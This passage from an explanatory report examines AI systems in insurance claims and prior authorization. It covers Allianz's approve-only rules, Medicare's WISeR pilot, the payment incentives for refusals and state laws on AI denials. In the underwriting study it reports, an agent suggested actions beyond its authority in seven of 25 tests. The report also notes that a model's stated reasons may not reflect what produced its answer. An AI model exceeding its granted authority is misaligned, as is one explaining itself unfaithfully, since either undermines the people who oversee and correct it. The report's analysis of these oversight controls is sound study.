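The small amounts limit the harm from a mistake, and food claims rarely involve a dispute about who was at fault. Allianz is exploring similar agents for travel delays, simple car claims and property damage. A car claim can depend on conflicting accounts of a collision, so a reviewer would need much more than a summary to decide it fairly.

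### Automatic payments for pets and travelers

Allianz gives its software more authority over pet insurance claims in Germany. The software reads a vet's invoice, checks details such as the date and policy number, and compares them with the policy. It sends uncertain cases to staff and pays simple ones within hours. In 2025 it processed 49.7% of pet claims with no human involvement.

Allianz's *The Top 10 Questions and Answers* nevertheless describes employees as "the final decisionmakers" under a consistent human-in-the-loop principle. In pet insurance, this can only mean that employees check samples, take over when a customer complains and can overrule the software. That is reasonable supervision for small payments, but it is much weaker than Nemo's rule. Allianz describes the automated pet claims in terms of payouts and does not say whether the software can also refuse an item on an invoice.

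Allianz's American travel business states its limit more clearly. Allianz Partners (2024), the group's travel and assistance company, announced that AI would automatically pay certain types of claims but that "only humans deny claims, and only after a comprehensive review of the file." This is an approve-only rule like UnitedHealth's, but it also sets a standard for the review. A physician who signed a batch of denials, as Cigna's medical directors did, would break it.

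According to Travel Weekly's *AI is shortening Allianz's insurance claims process*, the average travel claim now takes four days instead of 19. Allianz processes 71% of claims within 12 hours, and 65% are eligible for automation. AI reviews most claims and recommends them for approval. A representative told ITIJ, a travel insurance magazine, that the software quickly determines whether a claim is ready to pay or needs further handling.

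Waiting times vary much more between customers than these averages show. If 71% of claims finish within half a day and the overall average is four days, the other 29% must take about 13 days on average. This slower group presumably includes most of the difficult claims and nearly all the refusals, though these customers may still wait less than they did before.

Otera supplies AI agents to Allianz Partners. Its *Allianz Partners transforms claims, targeting €300M in profit uplift* says that these agents check coverage, assess liability, settle cases, write to customers and trigger payments. It reports that more than 90% of claims on the affected lines of business now run from start to finish without a person, up from less than 10%, and that only a small number of complex cases go to specialists. Otera has an obvious interest in making the system sound autonomous, and the figures cover only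 the lines of business that already use it.

Otera does not mention who issues denials. If the American rule applied everywhere, every denial would have to come from the fewer than 10% of claims that reach a specialist. That is possible if Allianz Partners refuses few claims. But an agent that can "settle" a claim can presumably also reduce the payment, which the American promise does not cover.

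PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* repeats a World Economic Forum article's description of Otera, in which people still take part in oversight and processing time fell from days to minutes. Otera's own average is 3.5 days, so only the quickest claims can take minutes. "Oversight" is also a loose word for a system in which no person looks at most customers' claims.

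In July 2026, Allianz Partners said it would cut 1,500 to 1,800 jobs in Europe, about 7% to 8% of its more than 22,000 employees, partly because of AI (Claims Journal, *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs*, 2026). Whether the company can keep its promise to review each refused claim comprehensively will depend partly on how many experienced handlers remain, because such reviews take time. The cuts will not necessarily leave too few reviewers, since automation has also removed much of their work.

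Allianz also has a recommend-only tool, Insurance Copilot, that gathers information for claims handlers and flags things they might miss. Allianz says that handlers still decide on coverage and payment, and that the tool helps avoid unnecessary payouts. If it flags only reasons to pay less, its advice will push handlers toward lower payouts. A fairer design would also flag losses the customer could have claimed but did not.

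| Allianz system | What software may issue alone | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Food claims in Australia | Nothing | Decide every payout |
| Pet claims in Germany | Payments on simple claims | Handle uncertain cases and complaints, and check samples |
| Travel claims in the US | Payments on some types of claim | Issue every denial after reviewing the file |
| Otera's agents at Allianz Partners | Settlements and payments | Handle a small number of complex cases |
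| Insurance Copilot | Nothing | Decide coverage and payment |

### Lemonade's statement on declined claims

Lemonade, an American insurer that sells mainly through an app, has advertised payments within seconds. Its 2020 share prospectus described a claims bot, AI Jim, that paid or declined about a third of claims without human involvement. In May 2021 the company wrote on Twitter that it examined customers' claim videos for "non-verbal cues" of fraud. After critics objected, it deleted the posts and said that it never lets AI reject claims. It also said that it used facial recognition to spot one person claiming under several names, and that human investigators reviewed the flagged claims.

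The prospectus and the 2021 statement seem to conflict. Both could be accurate if the automatic refusals came from fixed rules, for example when a loss was smaller than the deductible (the part the customer pays). Or Lemonade may have changed its practice between the two. The 2021 statement predates today's language-model agents, so it is weak evidence of what the company's software is allowed to do now.

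### Fraud alerts at Swiss Re and Zurich

Swiss Re Corporate Solutions insures businesses, whose claims can involve hundreds or thousands of documents. In mid-2024 it introduced ClaimsGenAI, which sorts incoming reports and emails, extracts data and searches for patterns from more than two decades of earlier claims. Swiss Re's *How Generative AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims* reports over 1,000 alerts for "potential irregularities" in the first year. The company handles more than 40,000 corporate claims a year, so if each alert concerned a different claim, the tool flagged about one in 40.

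The tool also looks for losses that someone else caused. If a contractor started a fire at a customer's warehouse, for instance, Swiss Re can pay the customer and then recover the money from the contractor. A dedicated team examines these cases, and the tool found hundreds that claims handlers had missed. Customers may also get their deductible back if the recovery succeeds.

Swiss Re says its fraud alerts led to "multiple expert reviews" and that people keep the authority to decide. It also says it turned a significant share of the cases into savings "by avoiding inappropriate claims," which must mean that it refused or reduced some payments after an alert. The software didn't make those decisions, but some might not have happened without it. If the claims were fraudulent, this is what the tool should achieve.

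Swiss Re has not published what share of the tool's alerts its experts dismissed or how long the reviews delayed payment. The number of false alerts depends on how common fraud is. Suppose the tool catches three-quarters of fraudulent claims. If 1% of 40,000 claims were fraudulent, 300 of its 1,000 alerts would be correct and the other 700 would concern honest customers. If 3% were fraudulent, 900 would be correct and 100 would be false. A large company can at least have its lawyers or insurance broker argue its case.

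Individual customers have less help. Zurich uses software from Quantexa that connects the people, addresses and businesses in a claim with other claims and an industry fraud register. According to Insurtech Insights' *Zurich Strengthens Its Fraud Defences with Quantexa Real-Time AI*, the software gives the claims handler a rating of how likely fraud is. The handler decides whether to refer the customer to investigators, and a low rating speeds up the claim. A customer could get a high rating because a previous tenant at the same address committed fraud, and might notice only an unexplained delay.

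Insurers recognize this problem. Based on interviews with executives at Swiss Re and the travel insurer Cover Genius, *Claims still require a human touch* (Si, 2024) gives false accusations of fraud as a reason to keep people in the process. A reviewer can correct a false accusation only by examining evidence beyond the rating. The insurer should give the reviewer the facts behind an alert and ask the customer about them before refusing to pay.

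### One storm claim and seven controls

Companies can build limits on an agent into the software instead of relying on written rules. Suppose the homeowner with the storm-damaged roof submits six photographs and a repair bill for $4,800. The insurer's agent is allowed to pay small claims, but it can't refuse a claim, only recommend that it be refused. The agent concludes that the roof was already worn out, which the policy excludes, and recommends paying nothing.

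The agent's account in the claims system can save a recommendation but cannot mark the claim as refused or send a refusal letter. This is a stronger safeguard than telling the agent not to refuse claims, because a language model can fail to follow an instruction. But the homeowner could still go unpaid if the agent asks for an inspection report and a fixed rule closes the file because it is incomplete, as can happen when a hospital's documents are missing.

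The agent's payment ceiling is $2,000, so the $4,800 bill should go to an employee. This works only if the ceiling applies to the amount claimed. If it applies to the amount the agent proposes to pay, the agent could value the storm damage at $1,900, pay that and leave the homeowner $2,900 short. A ceiling limits the insurer's loss from a wrong payment but does little for a customer whom the agent underpays.

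Under a **confidence threshold**, the insurer sends a claim to an employee if the agent's confidence in its answer is below 90%. The score is useful only if the insurer has checked that answers with 90% confidence are right about nine times in ten. An agent can be 95% confident and wrong, perhaps because a blurred photograph makes storm damage look like wear. Managers can also lower the threshold to save money or clear a backlog.

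Under **mandatory referral**, some claims go to a person however confident the agent is, including every claim it proposes to refuse. This rule covers the homeowner's claim. Referral rules are more reliable when they depend on simple data, such as whether the proposed payment is lower than the bill. A rule that sends vulnerable customers to a specialist could fail if the agent missed the homeowner's mention of a newborn baby in the house.

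**Citation of the policy.** The agent must cite the clause behind its recommendation, and another program checks that the clause exists. Here the agent correctly cites the exclusion for wear. But the homeowner paid extra for an endorsement, a page that changes the main policy, and this one covers storm damage to older roofs. The citation passes the check even though the recommendation is wrong, and the reviewer will discover the error only by reading the endorsement.

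An employee has to record a reason before refusing the claim. If the system offers a menu of reasons or text the agent has already written, this can take two seconds, and the record will look the same as one from a careful review. Asking the employee to identify the photograph or document that decided the claim would at least encourage them to open the file.

The system's log saves the documents the agent used, its recommendation and the reviewer's action. Allianz and the AI company Anthropic are developing systems that record each decision, its rationale and its data sources. In the homeowner's case, the log shows that only five of the six photographs loaded. The sixth shows shingles that the wind had torn off. That evidence could win an appeal, but it would prevent the refusal only if someone checked the log first. The agent's written rationale is less reliable than the list of files, because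 a language model's stated reasons may differ from what produced its answer.

Permissions and mandatory referral are the strongest protections because they can ensure that an employee handles the refusal. The other controls help that employee, or someone else later, find a mistake. Even with all seven controls in place, an insurer could still wrongly refuse the homeowner's claim if the reviewer had 300 other files to finish that day.

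### An underwriting agent that criticizes its own draft

Roy and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, tested several of these controls in underwriting, the work of deciding whether to insure a business and on what terms. Their agent, which runs on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads the application, looks up the insurer's guidelines and drafts a recommendation to accept, decline or refer the business. A second copy of the model then critiques the draft by checking the facts, looking for broken guidelines and considering at least one hypothetical problem. The first agent revises the draft once before it goes to a human underwriter.

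The agent can read databases but not change them, and its output form has no field for issuing a policy. It must cite its sources, and the system logs both its analysis and the underwriter's decision. Roy and Singh ran it on 500 cases (100 simple, 250 medium and 150 complex) from a set that experts had checked.

| Result | Agent alone | Agent with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that matched the experts | 92% | 96% |
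| Matches on complex cases | 85% | 93% |
| Cases containing invented details | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Risky businesses wrongly recommended for acceptance | 18 | 5 |
| Median processing time | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |

One restaurant stated on its application that it served no alcohol, but the attached menu listed a full bar. The agent alone missed the contradiction and recommended standard terms. The critic flagged it, and the revised draft made coverage conditional on an explanation. In 30 tests with deliberately inconsistent information, the agent caught the problem 13 times alone and 27 times with the critic. About one in eight of the critic's objections were unfounded.

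In the 25 tests most relevant to claims, which covered the agent's authority, the agent suggested actions beyond that authority seven times without the critic and never with it. Its instructions prohibited binding decisions. Zero failures in 25 tests could still mean a true failure rate of up to about 12%, so the critic alone would be a poor safeguard. The stronger protection was that the agent could not carry out its suggestions.

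An insurer would have to change the critic before using this design for claims. Roy and Singh instructed it to be skeptical and to approve a recommendation only if it could verify the important facts. In underwriting, that caution protects the insurer from bad risks. About 3% of the final recommendations were unnecessarily strict. A claims critic with the same instructions might look for reasons not to pay. It would protect customers better if it challenged every proposed refusal and looked for evidence in the customer's favor.

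The 96% figure measures the accuracy of the agent's recommendations, and the study does not establish how accurate the final human decisions would be. In 500 cases, the agent would make 20 wrong recommendations. If underwriters corrected ten of them but changed ten right answers to wrong ones, their review would not improve accuracy. Roy and Singh list the underwriters' override rate among their measures but publish no figure for it. They also warn that underwriters may rely on the AI too much, and describe their results as an upper limit on what a company could expect with real applications.

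### A system for analyzing claim denials

*Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis* (Campos, Martins and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that predicts whether a health insurer will deny a claim and explains what might change the result. It is meant for claims analysts and hospital billing staff. A coordinating agent calls four specialist agents, which estimate the risk of denial, identify the main reasons, look for risky combinations of medical codes and test possible changes to the claim. The coordinator also searches policy documents and writes a report. Another agent then removes names and other identifying details.

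The team created 99,079 artificial claims, 27.4% of which ended in denial or partial payment. They trained the prediction model on most of these claims and tested the complete system on 100 high-risk claims kept out of the training. The average analysis took 17 seconds. About 98% of the numbers in the reports matched the evidence the agents had received, and 214 of 216 policy citations led to passages the system had retrieved. The privacy step removed all 280 identifiers that the team's scanners found in the drafts.

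Those are good results for tracing statements to their sources, but a traceable statement can still be wrong or irrelevant. In the team's worked example, the claim was with a fictional insurer, Harvest Grove. The system found no Harvest Grove rule on prior authorization for the treatment, so it relied partly on policy documents from three other invented insurers. Those citations would pass the team's check because the passages exist and the system retrieved them. The system reported that the specific rule was missing but still rated its overall confidence at 0.87 out of 1, or "high."

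Some of its advice was also questionable. The report recommended obtaining prior authorization, although its own model predicted that this would raise the risk of denial from 79.8% to 94.3%. It said that shortening the processing time, which had reached 55 days, would help most. But a hospital that sends its documents promptly still cannot make the insurer decide quickly. A long delay may also mean that the insurer already doubts the claim, in which case a faster decision would not make approval more likely.

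The prediction model was right about 81 of the 100 high-risk claims, and the other 19 were paid in full. A hospital might spend unnecessary time improving those 19 claims, which would do little harm. But if an insurer used the same predictions to recommend denials, it would recommend denying 19 claims that deserved payment under the rules of the artificial data. With real claims, a model that learns from an insurer's past denials would also learn from the insurer's mistakes.

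Neither study measured whether reviewers make better decisions with the system than without it. Campos and colleagues did not test their reports on analysts or billing staff, and only 23 of the 100 reports were free of technical jargon. The privacy step might also make it harder to notice when a report cites the wrong insurer's policies. In the worked example, the cited policies belonged to other companies, but the privacy step had replaced the insurers' names with codes, so a reviewer would have to compare strings of letters and numbers to find the mistake.

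## Medicare's WISeR pilot: AI screening with a required human denial

Insurers such as UnitedHealth and Allianz chose their own limits on AI, but the US government set the limit for the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has six technology companies screen requests for care with AI and requires a clinician to review every refusal. CMS also pays the companies a share of what their refusals save.

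The pilot applies to traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for care directly and physicians have rarely needed advance approval. It started on January 1, 2026, and will last six years, according to CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025). It covers 13 services that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, including steroid injections for back pain, neck fusion surgery, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. CMS has good reason to check some of these services. The health department's inspector general warned that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes had risen nearly 700% in two years, as CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports.

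### How a request reaches a clinician

Suppose the hip patient has traditional Medicare, lives in Texas and needs a steroid injection for back pain. The physician can first ask for approval from Cohere Health, the company CMS assigned to Texas. If the physician gives the injection without asking and sends the bill, the regional contractor that processes Medicare claims holds it until Cohere has reviewed the medical record. Either way, Cohere must apply Medicare's existing coverage rules. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) tells companies to use "enhanced technology" together with clinicians, and to answer normally within three days, or two if the patient's health is at serious risk.

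CMS calls a refusal at this stage a "non-affirmation." Before issuing one, the company must have a clinician review the request and "confirm that it does not meet Medicare coverage criteria." The guide has no such requirement for approvals, so AI can approve a request without a clinician's review but cannot deny one. UnitedHealth has a similar rule, but a government agency can enforce this one. Cohere says its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals," according to Health Care Uncovered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*.

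The word "confirm" suggests that the software may propose a denial before the clinician sees the file. In the guide, CMS sets no minimum review time and does not say whether the clinician may see the software's answer before forming a view.

Some requests also fail without a medical review. A company can dismiss a request because the patient's Medicare number is missing or the physician sent it to the company for the wrong state. If a physician bills without first seeking approval and does not send the medical record within 45 days of the company's request, the regional contractor denies the claim. CMS's documents are less clear on whether a clinician reviews refusals for technical errors. CMS's guide lists these errors as a separate ground for refusal, while its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* says a clinician will review every refusal.

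A physician who disagrees with a refusal can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician who knows the specialty. But the physician can formally appeal only after Medicare denies a claim, which means providing the treatment, billing for it and waiting for the denial that automatically follows a refusal. Few physicians or patients will take that risk with an expensive implant, so a low number of appeals would be weak evidence that the refusals were right.

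Refusing one part of a treatment can also stop all of it. Fu's *New Medicare program using AI leaves WA patients in pain* describes Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle who could not have a back procedure because the program had refused one part of his treatment plan. Since April, companies have been able to approve some billing codes in a request and refuse others, and CMS can pay them for the codes they refuse.

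### What one more refusal is worth

CMS pays the companies nothing for an approval. For a refusal, it starts with the average amount that Medicare pays in that area for a visit that includes the service, leaving out the patient's share. It then subtracts a discount equal to the share of claims for the service that Medicare was already denying as medically unnecessary in 2025, since the company did not create those savings. The company receives 25% of the remainder, adjusted for its quality score. (EFF, a digital-rights group, put the share at up to 20% in March, but the current guide says 25%.)

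If the average payment is $1,000 and the discount is 10%, a refusal that stands earns a company with a good quality score $1,000 × 0.90 × 0.25, or $225. The quality adjustment changes this amount very little.

| Quality score | Payment for one refusal | Refusals needed to earn $22,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 85% to 100% | $225.00 | 100 |
| 60% to 84% | $213.75 | 106 |
| Below 60% | $202.50 | 112 |

The penalty for inaccurate or late decisions is weak, because a company that fell from the top band to the bottom could make up the lost income with 12 more refusals for every 100.

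A company loses its payment for a denial if the physician resubmits successfully or wins an appeal, and CMS takes the money back if it has already paid. The company also bears the cost of each new review. CMS argues that these rules give companies a reason to decide correctly the first time.

Suppose a company wrongly refuses the $1,000 injection. The clinician's first review costs $40, and a second review with a telephone call costs another $60 (both figures are invented). Compared with an automatic approval, the company gains $185 if the physician gives up and loses $100 if the physician resubmits and wins. Wrong refusals would therefore be profitable on average unless physicians reversed about 65% of them. For a $10,000 service, the company would receive $2,250, and the break-even reversal rate would be 96%. The incentive is strongest for expensive services, where the waste that CMS wants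 to prevent is also greatest.

A successful resubmission cancels the company's payment for the first refusal only if the physician sends it within 120 days of that refusal. CMS treats a later resubmission as a new request for payment purposes, and the company apparently keeps the money for the first refusal even if it then approves the care. Physicians who have to wait weeks for each answer could miss the deadline.

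Starting in July 2026, an exemption program lets physicians skip the reviews for at least a year if they submit at least ten requests and have 90% of them approved. This also suits the companies, because reviewing a request that they approve costs them money and earns them nothing. But a physician with exactly ten requests would miss the exemption after two mistaken refusals.

CMS has stronger tools than the quality score. It audits decisions, and it can demand a corrective action plan, withhold payment or remove a company from the pilot. The threat of losing the whole contract could easily outweigh $225 if audits find the wrong refusals, but that requires someone to reread the patient's record, whereas a late answer is easy to detect from the dates.

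### Results in the six states

Much of what outsiders know comes from CMS records that EFF sued in March to obtain. The records include status reports from Medicare's regional contractors, complaints from physicians, and letters CMS sent between January and March questioning four of the six companies.

Virtix Health approved 47% of requests in Washington through March 30. This is the most quoted result, and Health Care Uncovered published it in a summary of an advocacy group's white paper. The figure probably comes from a contractor's status report of the same date, which EFF obtained. EFF found that Virtix had refused more requests than it approved, and that Virtix and one other company had together refused more than 20,000 in three months. The other company is probably Zyter in Arizona, because one regional contractor serves both states. The 47% figure therefore seems to come from government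 records, although an advocacy group publicized it.

The 47% approval rate is a share of decisions, and one patient can account for several. If a company refuses a request because a scan is missing and approves it a week later, the approval rate is 50%, even though the patient got the care. In principle, a 47% rate could mean that almost every patient eventually gets approval after one or two refusals, or that half of them never do.

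Federal and company officials estimated that 62% of requests in Texas were approved on the first try, according to a Washington Post investigation that Health Care Uncovered cites. That figure excludes approvals on later attempts, so it can't be compared directly with Washington state's. Both rates are low compared with those of Medicare Advantage plans, but those plans review many kinds of care, while CMS chose these 13 services because it already suspected overuse.

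| State | Company | Approvals | Reported problems | CMS letter released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Zyter | – | CMS learned in February that no decision letters had gone out | Yes |
| New Jersey | Genzeon | – | 459 cases awaiting a letter on February 6, some for 23 days | Yes |
| Ohio | Innovaccer | Planned to approve everything at first | Request portal not working a month after its due date | Yes |
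| Oklahoma | Humata Health | – | Confusion and extra trips for patients | No |
| Texas | Cohere Health | 62% on first try | Delays and disputed refusals | No |
| Washington | Virtix Health | 47% of decisions to March 30 | Waits of two to three weeks; incomplete letters | Yes |

*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) describes the letters and the companies' replies. Genzeon accepted "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes of its backlog. Zyter, which had joined about a month after the others, said its problems were technical and "did not affect the clinical review process." That may be true, but a correct decision doesn't help a patient if the physician never receives it.

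About a month before the launch in Ohio, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was unfinished and not fully tested, and said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. CMS went ahead anyway. In March, according to EFF, an Ohio medical provider reported waiting more than a month and a half for the tracking number required on the bill, while patients had to cancel surgery. If Innovaccer was still approving every request then, those patients' requests would have been approved regardless of the wait.

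In Washington, a survey of 16 hospitals in April found that procedures that used to take about two weeks from request to completion were often taking four to eight. The University of Washington's hospitals waited an average of 15 to 20 days for answers to both urgent and routine requests, according to RISE's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays, higher costs*. CMS told Virtix in March that it had received complaints about blank or incomplete decision letters and "denial patterns that raise questions." It later ordered the company to submit a corrective action plan, but the order was for missing the three-day deadline, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). The public record doesn't show whether CMS resolved its questions about the denials.

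CMS does not appear to have published any figures on appeals. Healthcare Dive reported that 31 House Democrats asked the agency in June how many patients appeal, how many refusals companies reverse after talking to the physician, and how long physicians wait for a tracking number. That wait matters because the three-day limit seems to cover only the company's decision, so a company could meet it while the physician still lacked the number needed for the bill.

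#### Fewer procedures

In the newest study, Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University compared how much care patients received in the six pilot states and in the rest of the country, before the pilot and during its first six months. Relative to other states, steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other targeted services by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Services outside the pilot did not change significantly, so the pilot probably caused the drop.

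Neprash told HealthDay that the researchers cannot yet tell whether patients missed wasteful care or care they needed. Some of the care may only have been delayed. If the pilot had added four weeks to the wait for every procedure without stopping any, four weeks' worth of procedures would have moved past the end of the 26-week study period, lowering the count by about 15%. Washington's hospitals reported extra waits of two to six weeks. Figures for the second half of 2026 would help distinguish delayed care from missed care, because a one-time delay would lower the count only temporarily, while refusals and discouraged physicians would keep it down.

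### The agency's defense and the critics' case

CMS's strongest argument is that the coverage rules have not changed. A company that applies them correctly refuses only care that Medicare was never supposed to pay for. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS center running the pilot, told CBS News that it "aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care." Traditional Medicare has its own bad incentive, since it pays physicians for each procedure, including unnecessary ones.

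That is a good argument for reviewing some of these services, but not for paying reviewers for refusals. Medicare's regional contractors already review claims, and CMS covers their costs whatever they decide. CMS could have paid the technology companies a fee per request, with a bonus for accuracy, and kept the rest of the pilot.

Critics doubt that having a clinician sign each refusal protects patients. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports EFF's view that "having a human in the loop is probably not enough," because the protection depends on whether reviewers have enough time and the authority to overrule the software. Virtix says on its website that AI does not replace doctors in the program. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in May that the notice creating the pilot "effectively transfers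 decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies, and that CMS should have submitted the notice to Congress first.

Congress may still end the pilot. In July the Senate voted 46 to 50, along party lines, against taking up a repeal, but the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot the month before. Hanson notes that the current spending law expires on December 11 and that its replacement could include such a ban. CMS, meanwhile, has been considering expansion. A planning document from June 2025, among the records EFF obtained, lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions. A three-week wait, which is painful for someone with a bad back, could be dangerous for a patient with cancer.

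### Inexperience, payment or weak human review

A rushed start by inexperienced companies best explains the delays. CMS launched the pilot six months after announcing it. According to Health Care Uncovered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*, Virtix's main business had been medical coding for Medicare Advantage insurers, which is different work from judging whether a patient needs an injection. The payment terms don't directly reward leaving requests unanswered, because a company earns nothing from those requests, and the same problems appeared in Ohio, where the company had planned to approve everything. The terms may still have contributed, because a company that earns nothing from approvals has little reason to hire more people to speed them up.

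The refusals are harder to explain. All six companies work under the same payment rate and the same rule on clinicians, so neither can account by itself for differences between states, although either could push refusals up everywhere. Inexperience could do so too, since physicians who have never filled in these forms will leave things out. Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | What the data would show |
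|---|---|
| Inexperience | Most early refusals cite missing documents, and first-try approvals rise month by month |
| Payment terms | Companies refuse expensive services more often than cheap ones when the medical evidence is equally strong |
| Weak human review | Clinicians almost never overrule a refusal that the software proposes, but approve many of the same files when they cannot see its answer |

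The payment terms are the biggest long-term worry. The companies should get faster with practice, but they will still earn money only from refusals, and they employ the clinicians who are supposed to correct the software.

CMS could check the decisions by having clinicians at the regional contractors review a random sample of refused and approved files, without telling them what the company or its software had decided. If those clinicians refused about as many, the refusals would be due to strict coverage rules or poor paperwork. If they approved many more, CMS could check whether the disputed refusals were mostly from the pilot's first months or mostly for services with high payments.

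## American law on AI denials and how it is enforced

The WISeR rule that a clinician must confirm each refusal binds only the six companies in the pilot. Most other legal limits on AI denials come from the states. California passed its law in 2024, and Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas followed in 2025. The wording of these laws differs, though summaries make them sound alike, and it can determine whether an insurer complies just by having a physician click "agree."

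### The wording of five state laws

| Law | Central words | Software covered | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity | AI, algorithms and other software tools | January 2025 |
| Maryland HB 820 | Software "may not deny, delay, or modify health care services" | AI, algorithms and other software tools | October 2025 |
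| Texas SB 815 | Reviewers may not use software to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination" | Algorithms that make, suggest or recommend decisions | September 2025, for plans starting or renewing from January 2026 |
| Nebraska LB 77 | AI "shall not be the sole basis" of a denial | AI-based algorithms | January 2026 |
| Arizona HB 2175 | The medical director must use "independent medical judgment" | Not specified | July 2026 |

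Nebraska sets the loosest limit on AI. Under the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 77* (2025), AI can't be the only basis for a denial, but the AI clause doesn't specify what else the decision must rest on. Other parts of the law are stricter. A physician must make any adverse determination on prior authorization, unless the person requesting the care is not a physician, in which case another clinician in the same field may make it. The law also bars review companies from being paid based on how many denials they issue, so a private insurer in Nebraska could not copy WISeR's payment terms.

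Maryland, Texas and California instead prohibit software from making the decision. Maryland's ban is the broadest as written because it isn't limited to medical necessity. Read literally, the clause in the Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 820* (2025) would stop software from rejecting an incomplete form. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) covers only decisions based at least partly on medical necessity, which leaves out purely administrative denials.

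Both states also forbid software to delay care. California gives insurers up to five business days for an ordinary decision, so "delay" there presumably means a decision to put off an answer, not normal time in a queue. California's ban therefore probably still allows approve-only systems, in which requests that the software doesn't approve wait for a reviewer.

Texas legislators considered a stricter rule than the one they passed. The committee version of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* (2025) would have barred reviewers from using software even to suggest, recommend or assist in making a denial. The final law, which passed with only 13 votes against, bars them only from using it to make a denial "wholly or partly." KLRD describes the law as allowing insurers to use AI only for administrative support and fraud detection. That overstates the restriction, because the law restricts only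 adverse determinations, and software may still approve care.

Arizona's law, *House Bill 2175* (Arizona Legislature, 2025), doesn't mention AI. Before an insurer denies a claim or a prior authorization request as medically unnecessary, its medical director must individually review the denial and may "not rely solely on recommendations from any other source." Because the rule covers recommendations from any source, including a nurse, an insurer can't avoid the rule by arguing that its software isn't AI.

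An earlier Arizona House version of the law explicitly banned AI denials. It also made it unprofessional conduct for a clinician to deny care without an individual review. That provision, which the final law omits, could have put reviewers' licenses at risk and given them a strong reason to read each patient's file.

Banning denials by software alone changed little in some states. According to Kwei's *Use of AI for Utilization Review Denials*, a presentation by Maryland's insurance regulator, the state had long allowed only physicians to issue adverse decisions. California had also reserved medical-necessity denials for physicians and other qualified professionals. The new laws matter more for their other requirements, such as inspections, disclosure and limits on data. In California, for example, software may not base its determination solely on group data, so an insurer could not rely only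 on how long similar patients had stayed in a nursing facility.

### A four-second review under each law

Suppose the hip patient has a plan that state law covers, and the insurer's AI recommends denying the twenty days of rehabilitation. A physician employed by the insurer reads the recommendation and agrees after four seconds, without opening the hospital's record. The middle row of the table shows how each law would probably apply, based only on its text, because no court appears to have ruled on the AI clauses yet.

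| What happens | Nebraska | Texas | Maryland | California | Arizona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software denies the request and no person looks | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| Physician agrees after four seconds | Probably legal | Disputable | Disputable | Illegal | Probably illegal |
| Physician reads the record, then agrees | Legal | Probably legal | Legal | Legal | Legal |

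In Nebraska, the insurer would argue that the denial had two bases, the AI's recommendation and the physician's judgment. The patient could reasonably reply that a physician who saw only the recommendation had no other basis. But an insurer could avoid this argument by displaying the patient's diagnosis on the same screen.

The dispute in Texas would be about the word "partly." The patient could argue that software that proposes a denial has partly made it, especially since the law's definition includes systems that only suggest or recommend. The insurer could answer that legislators deliberately removed the ban on recommendations, and the drafting history favors the insurer. In Maryland, the software has not formally denied anything, but the law also forbids it to "replace the role of a health care provider," and a reviewer who agrees in four seconds arguably lets it do that.

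California's law gives the patient the best case because it requires the physician to decide by reviewing and considering the treating physician's recommendation, the patient's medical history where applicable, and the individual circumstances. A physician who never opened the record has not done so. In the PxDx lawsuit, a federal judge accepted a similar argument at an early stage. In Arizona, such a physician has probably also broken the law by relying solely on a recommendation, although "independent medical judgment" is a vaguer requirement than California's list of things to consider.

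No state statute specifies how long a reviewer must spend on a review, a gap that Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, criticizes in *Distributing Risk in an Age of AI* (2026). He also objects that no state statute specifies which materials a reviewer must examine, but California and, since June 2026, Washington do list what a reviewer must consider.

The laws also differ in which software they cover. Cigna denies that PxDx is an algorithm, but that argument would not help it under the California and Maryland laws, which also cover any "other software tool." Nebraska's AI clause probably would not apply to PxDx, though the state's requirement that a physician make the decision would still apply to prior authorization.

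### Laws passed in 2026

Most of the 2026 laws bar insurers from denying care based on AI output alone. Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists such rules in Alabama, Colorado, Georgia and Iowa. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) adds Minnesota. The laws in Colorado and Georgia don't take effect until January 2027.

State laws differ in their details. Iowa lets AI do the first review of a request but not serve as the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading it. In Georgia, AI may not issue an adverse determination until a person has conducted a review with the participation of a clinician who has relevant expertise, and it may not override that clinician's judgment. Utah followed Arizona in requiring independent medical judgment, according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026).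 Utah also requires insurers to disclose their use of AI.

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) forbids AI as the "sole means" of a denial, which is a weak test on its own, but it also requires a clinician to consider the same three kinds of information that California requires. The bill makes the approve-only rule law by letting algorithms process and approve requests, but not deny care as medically unnecessary without human review. The hip patient's four-second denial would therefore be illegal in Washington too.

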